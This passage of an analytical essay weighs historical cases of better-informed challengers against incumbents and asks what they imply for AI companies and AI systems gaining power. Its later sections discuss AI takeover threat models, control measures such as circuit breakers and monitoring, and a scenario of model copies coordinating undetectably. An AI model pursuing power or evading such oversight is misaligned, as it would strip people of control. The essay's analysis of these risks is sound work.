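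Dependence on the incumbent separates the two groups better, since most of the winners could start without the incumbent's help. Credit scoring and XCON needed the incumbent's consent. They got it, and the lenders and Digital's managers stayed in charge. Medallion doesn't fit the pattern, because it depended on very few people and still stayed small. With only 19 rows, someone could probably find another feature that separates the groups just as well.

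### Which failures were real tests

A real test needs a proven advantage that someone had the chance to use, and most of the failures don't meet that standard.

Kantorovich's national plan, OGAS, the Policy Analysis Market and MYCIN never went into use. The planning board's dispute with Congress was mostly about aims. LTCM's early profits may have been payment for taking risk, and a coup ended Cybersyn.

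The Leeds program's lead disappeared in other hospitals, and the gains from the corporate markets were small or uncertain. XCON and the Authorizer's Assistant did what their owners wanted, so they weren't failures.

Only Kantorovich's factory plans, the volunteer forecasters and Medallion are real tests. The factory plans and the forecasters are good evidence that a real advantage can be wasted when the people who would have to use it gain little from doing so. Medallion is evidence that an advantage can bring great wealth without the cooperation of such people.

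None of those three was trying to take over an incumbent's decisions. The table has no clear example of a challenger that had a large, proven information advantage, tried to displace an incumbent, and failed. McNamara's analysts came closest, but their advantage was unproven on most questions other than the size of the Soviet army.

### How much a list of failures can prove

Choosing cases because they failed makes a list of failures weaker evidence, even if every case was a perfect test. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker.

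Suppose challengers with an information advantage fail either 90% of the time or 30% of the time, and both possibilities seem equally likely. A researcher picks seven challengers at random and finds that all seven failed. The chance of that is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, if challengers usually fail, and 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%, if they usually win. The first chance is 2,187 times the second, so the researcher can be almost certain that challengers usually fail.

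Suppose instead that the researcher searches history for seven failures. If there have been 100 challengers, there are 90 failures to find in the first case and 30 in the second, so the search will probably succeed either way. Say the chance of finding seven is 99% in the first case and 95% in the second. Finding them then raises the probability that challengers usually fail from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%.

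The first calculation is also valid only if the failures are independent, and the historical ones are not. *In the service of plenty*, a history of Kantorovich's career, reports that Starovsky, the head of the statistical agency, sent Kantorovich Gosplan's official refusal in 1944 and helped write another in 1954. Starovsky was later one of the strongest opponents of OGAS. The two Soviet failures may therefore be as much evidence about one official and his agency as about institutions in general. If two of the seven failures in the random sample counted as one, the ratio would drop from 2,187 to 729.

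Geddes recommends defining all the cases to which a claim should apply and, if there are too many to study, choosing among them at random to get a fair sample. For information advantages, a researcher could list every method that beat the existing decision-makers in a published test between 1950 and 2000, then draw 100 at random and record what had happened to each after 10 and 30 years. The list would have to be complete before anyone looked at the outcomes.

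Such a list would still miss methods that their owners kept secret, including some of the most profitable. A sample from business books would probably include too many winners. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that organizations visible today are the survivors, and that authors and journalists prefer to write about successful ones.

A fair study would also need to include challengers that had no information advantage. Suppose 10 of 100 challengers with an advantage displaced the incumbent, compared with 2 of 100 without one. The better-informed challengers would have failed 90% of the time, but their advantage might have made them five times as likely to succeed.

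### When incumbents fall to new entrants

Management researchers have studied many more contests between incumbents and newcomers, although most of their cases involve new products rather than better predictions. In 1986 Tushman and Anderson divided major technical changes into *competence-enhancing* ones, which build on what existing firms know, and *competence-destroying* ones, which require new skills and knowledge. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, competence-enhancing changes tend to strengthen firms already in the industry.

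Whether a new method adds to existing expertise or threatens it can depend on the institution. An oil company's engineers already understood refineries and could add linear programming to what they knew. Gosplan's economists had built their careers on a different theory of value, so the same mathematics threatened to make their expertise obsolete.

Incumbents can survive even when their technical knowledge loses its value. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, argue that it depends on what else a newcomer needs in order to sell the new technology. *Generic* assets, such as ordinary factory equipment, are available to anyone with money. *Specialized* assets, such as a trained sales force or a telephone network, take years to build. They tested this with data from 1972 to 1997 on four industries, in each of which newcomers had brought in a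 competence-destroying technology:

| Industry | New technology | Other assets needed | Incumbents' profitability afterward | Alliances per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | Declined | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | Declined | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Specialized | Improved | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Wireless telephony | Specialized | Improved | 53 |

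In pharmaceuticals, the start-up Genentech developed genetically engineered insulin, but the established company Eli Lilly took it through clinical trials and sold it. Digital was among the computer makers that lost market share.

The four industries support the theory, but other factors also affected each of them. Telecommunications profits improved shortly after the breakup of the Bell telephone monopoly, and American steelmakers had pension and health costs they could no longer afford.

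The theory fits the information cases fairly well. A diagnostic program needs patients, laboratories and licensed doctors, which its programmers can't simply buy, while a trading firm can buy computers and access to an exchange. This may help explain why better-informed challengers have gone further in trading than in medicine. EMI, which invented the CAT scanner, lost to General Electric, which already had a reputation among hospitals for quality and service.

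Incumbents also need access to the new method. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* makes this point about cancer drug research. It also applies to finance, where any mortgage lender could use Freddie Mac's program, but Renaissance kept its methods from the banks.

In the best-known theory of why incumbents fall, Clayton Christensen argued that well-managed companies focus on improving products for their best customers and neglect simpler, cheaper rivals, which then improve until they take over. Frankfurt's exchange partly fits this pattern, since it was cheap to run but at first offered worse liquidity than London.

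In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), King and Baatartogtokh tested the theory by asking experts about 77 examples from books by Christensen and a co-author. Only seven examples had all four features the theory describes. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that this reads the theory very literally. One feature accounts for much of the poor result, since only 17 examples involved incumbents improving their products beyond what customers needed.

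The experts' judgment of what happened to the incumbents is more useful here, and it doesn't depend on that reading. Incumbents floundered in 62% of the cases. The other 38% include credit scoring, which the experts thought had helped existing lenders. The rate for all challengers is probably well below 62%, since Christensen picked these cases as examples of his theory. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later article about the same study, acknowledges that the sample favored a supportive result.

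King and Baatartogtokh also found that in at least 30% of the cases, newcomers may have won partly because there were so many of them. Incumbents also looked for good business models but could try fewer. If 50 challengers each have an independent 2% chance of displacing an incumbent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An incumbent can therefore be in serious danger even if nearly every challenger fails, and a list of failed challengers would not show that danger.

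### How the verdict changes with time

Several methods looked like failures, or at best minor successes, years before they spread:

| Method | Early position | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear programming | Gosplan rejected it for the national plan in 1943 | Oil companies in the United States and Brazil were using it by 1967 |
| Electronic trading of Bund futures | 28% of the market in January 1996 | Over 99.9% in October 1998 |
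| Automated mortgage underwriting | Less than a quarter of eligible loans in early 1997 | About two thirds of home mortgages in 2002 |
| Trading with mathematical models | LTCM collapsed in 1998, and many quantitative funds lost heavily in August 2007 | Jane Street made more trading revenue than any bank in 2025 |

Linear programming took the longest to spread. INFORMS's *Chemical and Petroleum* traces its use in the oil industry to work for Gulf around 1949, which led to a method for blending aviation fuel. Two of the researchers involved, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, went on to work inside more than 100 companies, according to *Abraham Charnes and W.W. Cooper (et al.)* (2002). In the mid-1960s the users were still mainly large, technical organizations, and *From the Shadows* (1982) attributes the delay partly to expensive computers. By 1990, mathematical programming had reached every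 part of the oil business, from strategic planning to the control of refining processes, according to Bodington and Baker's *A History of Mathematical Programming in the Petroleum Industry* (1990).

Oil companies adopted linear programming, but the mathematicians did not gain power over them. Esso, Shell and Petrobras set up their own research groups, and their managers kept the right to make decisions. Over a longer period, the verdict on linear programming outside the Soviet Union therefore changes to *absorbed*, but not to displacement. In trading, the later success came too late for LTCM's partners, but it did bring other challengers money and market share, because firms like Jane Street owned their methods.

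A challenger's position can also weaken over time. An observer would have judged the Pentagon's analysts far more favorably in 1965 than in 1970, and the intelligence agencies' prediction market lost its funding after ten years.

A claim that better information brings power needs a deadline, because without one any failure could still count as a delayed success. Linear programming meets a 20-year deadline in the oil industry, at least as a method that incumbents absorbed. It misses even a 40-year deadline in Soviet national planning, since Gosplan still hadn't adopted Kantorovich's approach when he died in 1986.

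## Whether the pattern carries over to AI

The Leeds program and Kantorovich's cutting plans each did one job and needed people to run them and act on the results. Predicting that institutions will hold AI back in the same way means assuming that AI is similar enough to those tools. A forecaster who expects the opposite has to show that the differences matter, which is hard because every new technology differs from the last one in some way.

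People on both sides often argue about three forecasts at once:

1. AI will transform the economy.
2. The companies and governments that own AI will gain power over other people.
3. AI systems will gain power themselves and use it for aims that no person gave them.

Several people in the debate accept the first forecast and reject the third, and these positions are consistent. If owners kept perfect control of their systems, the second forecast could come true because the third did not.

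### The case that people will keep the power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely. In the disaster people fear, they say, capability first gives AI systems power, and the powerful systems then escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems can do without permission.

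They think engineers already know many ways to do this. A company can give a program access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that halts it when a measurement passes a set limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because either that person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses out to a competitor that skips the approval. This is a large concession, since it means that competition pushes routine decisions toward machines and that human control depends on audits and monitoring.

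Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that control AI badly to lose out in the market. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash makes the news and has an obvious victim, whereas a poorly controlled program for screening job applications could reject good candidates for years before anyone noticed.

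They also assume that people who use AI can keep up with AI working alone. They accept that this fails in chess, where a person paired with an engine can do little better than play the engine's moves. They think few real tasks are like that, because speed rarely matters so much and luck often limits how well anyone can do, with skilled people already near that limit. In April 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

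*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis in terms of a "long causal chain" from capability to effects on society, in which benefits and risks arise only when people deploy AI. In a newer essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on how much AI could change society. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will determine how quickly it affects society.

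Kapoor and his co-authors use the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Unlike many skeptics, they also ask whether testing could be faster. That question is a useful correction to the historical argument, which can make obstacles look permanent when they are not. American mortgage lenders, for example, were slow to adopt automated underwriting until a wave of refinancing gave them a reason to hurry.

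Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematics is easy to check because a computer can verify a proof. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Better agents could change that result quickly, and the team plans to repeat the test.

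Patel starts from a different observation, that power comes mostly from "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". A US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel concludes that automated firms will beat other firms through ordinary capitalist competition, and that no single AI will outthink everyone.

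Patel's argument is much less reassuring than it first sounds. A firm that outcompetes everyone gains a lot of power, partly by thinking better about prices, suppliers and products. The argument gives reason to think a lone genius machine is less likely to take over, but it doesn't settle who would control an automated firm that won in this way.

### How AI differs from the earlier challengers

Shortages of skilled people limited several of the old methods. The civilian agencies of the 1960s couldn't recruit enough analysts, and Digital needed a trained group just to keep XCON's rules up to date. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers can support. XCON could only work out how to fit parts into a computer, while a single AI model can do that, estimate demand for the computer and draft the letter to the customer.

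AI is also much easier to start using. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares a hospital's sepsis predictor with ChatGPT. The paper is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The hospital had to hold meetings, pay for the predictor, connect it to its systems and train its staff. A doctor can just type a question into ChatGPT, and one study found 76% of doctors had used it in making clinical decisions. A MYCIN consultation, by contrast, could take half an hour.

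The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, because the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The incident shows that a public failure needn't stop adoption, at least where mistakes do the user little harm.

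AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave military AI out of their analysis, so the two sides are partly describing different things. Their deeper disagreement is about time. AI Futures Project expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. On that view, careful monitoring is valuable early on but can't work forever.

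The earlier challengers also mostly gave advice. AI agents can write and run software, send messages and buy things, so they can carry out some decisions without waiting for anyone.

Copies might also cooperate better than people. A human organization has to combine a physicist who understands the technology with a politician who can win support, and the two may want different things. One long reply to Patel describes a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies of one model are skilled at both jobs and work toward the same goal in ways that people could neither prevent nor detect. That would remove the need for trust that Patel considers so important, but only among the copies. They would still depend on people for chips, electricity and permission until they could get these some other way. Identical copies would also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, much as LTCM's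 seemingly separate bets failed together.

### How much skill can make up for missing pieces

An AI system that tried to gain power would start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies around it. Chess offers a way to measure how much skill can make up for a disadvantage like this, because the stronger player can give odds, which means starting without some pieces.

The Elo system predicts results from the gap between two ratings. A player rated D points below the opponent can expect a score of

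1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player who is 400 points weaker can expect 1/11, or about 9%.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment by an amateur who began with a rating of about 1100 and played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. With equal pieces, the amateur's estimated chance of winning was 1 in 1.3 million, which implies a rating gap of roughly 2,450 points. With Stockfish missing a rook, the amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to win. In the winning game, a lucky opening allowed a series of equal trades, which helped the amateur because an extra piece counts for more when few others are left.

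One win in about 50 games is a poor record, but it is thousands of times better than one in 1.3 million. The experiment therefore seems to support the view that resources matter more than intelligence.

However, Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test because it looks for the best move against perfect replies. In a losing position, it has little reason to set traps that only a fallible opponent would fall into. Volunteers adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to give odds to humans. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* explains that for the first year they only changed a setting called "contempt". They then trained new versions for particular handicaps, which were much stronger. A Lichess article on the strategy notes that Leela avoids exchanges even when this objectively worsens its position. This denies its opponents the trades that helped the amateur beat Stockfish.

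An early version that played without its queen performed at about 1800 on the Lichess website's rating scale, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Later versions could challenge the best players in the world. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results of three matches against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The other results here come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025):

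| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Speed | Leela's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14 to 2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |
| A queen, with the opponent missing a knight | International masters and a grandmaster | Blitz | Scored over 86% in the first 300 games |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
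| A rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Most of the blitz games gave each player at most three minutes, plus up to two seconds per move, and bullet games are usually faster. In the classical games, each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

The last two rows show how much Leela's results depend on the time limit. In blitz, Leela scored about 75% against grandmasters with an average rating of 2714, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. Its results in the slow games corresponded to only 2321, almost 600 points lower. At that level, the Elo formula predicts that a 2714-rated grandmaster with 90 minutes to think would score about 91% against Leela with rook odds, while such grandmasters scored 25% in blitz. That prediction is an extrapolation, because the players in the slow games were much weaker, but a difference of hundreds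 of points is too large to dismiss.

Skill can therefore replace a lot of material when the opponent has to hurry, and much less when the opponent has time to think. This suggests that an AI system's advantage over people would be largest where they must respond in seconds, as in trading or cyberattacks, and smaller where a legislature can spend months on a question. It also makes the competitive pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor describe more worrying, because people do best when they have time to think, and a company that stops reviewing decisions to move faster gives that up.

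We can't infer from chess how much intelligence helps elsewhere. In tic-tac-toe, any careful adult can draw with a perfect player, so extra skill doesn't help. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year, however clever they are. In other contests, intelligence may help more than it does in chess. A chess engine can't invent new pieces or recruit its opponent's, whereas Cortés won by recruiting his opponents' subjects. But people facing an AI also have options that chess players lack, such as changing the rules, using AI systems of their own or switching the machine off.

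Someone who had seen only the games against Stockfish would have badly underestimated how well an engine could play without a rook, because nobody had yet trained one for that kind of game. Tests of current AI models in roles they weren't trained for could similarly lead forecasters to underestimate what models trained for those roles could do.

### Whether AI removes the old obstacles

**Consent.** Many past challengers failed because they needed help from the institutions they threatened. AI companies need that help less, because they can sell directly to individuals. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference cite a finding that, in August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has grown enormously since. AI Futures Project suggests that the amount users will pay is a simpler measure of how much AI matters to them, and notes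 that this amount is also growing at a historic pace.

Adoption on that scale rules out the kind of neglect that ended the Leeds program. But it doesn't show that customers have given AI authority over anything important, since people also pay for spreadsheets without giving them any authority. AI companies still need permission to build data centers and to operate in each country. Officials can withdraw permission quickly, even from a very successful firm, as India's regulator did with Jane Street.

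A challenger that needs people's consent might persuade them to give it, and researchers have found in experiments that AI can be at least as persuasive as people.

This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. They object that participants in the usual tests have little or nothing to lose. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Their broader claim, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, is more doubtful. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to fall at the human level. The best talker in a village seems unbeatable until someone meets the best talker in a city, and AI could likewise surpass the best human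 talkers.

Better persuasion would have helped some past challengers more than others. It might have won over the consultants who ignored the Leeds program, since they had little to lose from it. The managers at the Egorov plant would still have had good reason to resist until someone changed their targets.

AI covers many more subjects than XCON did, but people still do part of the work. In software, for example, people have to specify what a program should do and check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor call specifying it a surprisingly big part of the effort.

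To learn whether the human bottleneck is disappearing, a forecaster would need to know how many hours people spend on tasks as well as the share of tasks that still need a person. Suppose a change to a company's software used to take ten hours, eight to write and two for a person to specify and check. If AI does the writing instantly, the change takes two hours, so work goes five times as fast. If 12% of changes also need no human time, the average falls to 1.76 hours, and work goes 5.7 times as fast. If the other 88% then need only 12 minutes of a person's time each instead of two hours, work goes about 57 times as fast.

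**Limits to growth.** Medallion stopped growing because its own trades moved prices against it. An AI trading fund would have the same problem, and large amounts of cheap AI-written software would lower software prices. But a general AI system can move to another field when profits fall in one, as Jane Street moved from one market to the next. Its growth would then depend more on the supply of chips and electricity than on the size of any one market.

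**Imitation.** Incumbents often kept their position by learning the challenger's method, and AI makes this easier. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a bank or ministry could rent about the same capability as its rivals. This would help incumbents against other organizations, but it would not protect them from the AI systems themselves if the copies working for both sides shared an aim that neither side wanted.

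AI helps least when people have **aims other than accuracy**. More accurate prices would not have won over the senators who opposed bets on assassinations. Kapoor and colleagues give two current examples: resistance to self-driving cars, even though they are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice. They regard both as people protecting the status quo for its own sake. But similar rules could also keep people in control of decisions they have good reason to make themselves.

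### Decisions that people have already handed over

If institutions were transferring power to AI, some should by now be letting it make decisions that nobody reviews first. Utah's pilot with acne prescriptions is a clear but small example.

Informal influence is harder to measure and may be more important. AI Futures Project recounts that in April 2025 news organizations suggested AI had produced President Trump's tariff rates, because four popular chatbots recommended the same kind of calculation when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied this but would not say who had worked out the rates. The story may be false, but if it is true, a chatbot influenced world trade without having any decision rights, because an official copied its answer. A survey of government employees found that 51% used AI daily or several times a week, though most of that use was probably more mundane.

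Even people who doubt that AI will take power expect it to make many more decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan himself expects AI to take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. It argues that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and that it is unclear what they would turn to if AI took over mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would specify what they want from AI and supervise it, as factory workers now oversee machines that do what their predecessors did by hand.

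Machines become harder to supervise as they make more decisions. An essay from O'Reilly gives hiring as an example. Employers have long rejected qualified women and members of minorities, but a person once had to make each decision. A program can reject thousands of applicants before a supervisor has looked at one. An audit might find the bias later, but only if someone has a reason to order it.

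People who keep their formal authority can also lose the ability to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the right to do. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had opposed him were leaving the board. A company that could no longer operate without an AI system might have the same difficulty removing it, even if the system did not resist.

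The East India Company is an older and larger example. It began as an English trading firm and acquired an army, the right to collect taxes and finally control over much of India. Local rulers had often granted it privileges for reasons that made sense at the time. Such cases are useful because they show how a challenger can gain power without an open contest. But they are selected by outcome, just as collections of failed challengers are. Most trading companies never ruled territory, and most chief executives who are fired are not reinstated.

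### What the history can say about each forecast

The history is a fairly good guide to AI's effects on the economy. Linear programming, credit scoring and electronic trading all changed their industries while most of the existing firms survived. They took from a few months to several decades to spread, so we have good reason to expect delays with AI but can't predict how long they will last. AI has spread faster than most of the old methods, partly because individuals can adopt it without waiting for their employers.

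These cases are most relevant to whether AI's owners will gain power. Kantorovich and Glushkov depended on the state to use their ideas and gained little authority from them. Renaissance and Jane Street owned their methods and became very rich, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gained influence over lending across the United States. The leading AI companies own their models and sell access to them, so they are more like these four companies than like Kantorovich or Glushkov. The cases of advisers whom officials ignored therefore give little reason to expect AI companies to stay weak, although regulators and competitors could still limit them.

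The past cases provide very little evidence about whether AI systems could gain power for themselves. XCON was not trying to run Digital, and the Leeds program could not have tried to replace a surgeon. In every case involving a machine, people chose its purpose and decided how far to pursue it, so the machine's failure to take over is not evidence about what would happen if an AI system sought power. The conquistadors did want power, but they were people, and their information advantage is too doubtful for their case to show much.

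A forecast about AI systems seeking power has to be based mainly on evidence about AI itself: what aims the systems acquire in training, whether people can detect bad aims, and how much the systems can do before anyone can stop them.
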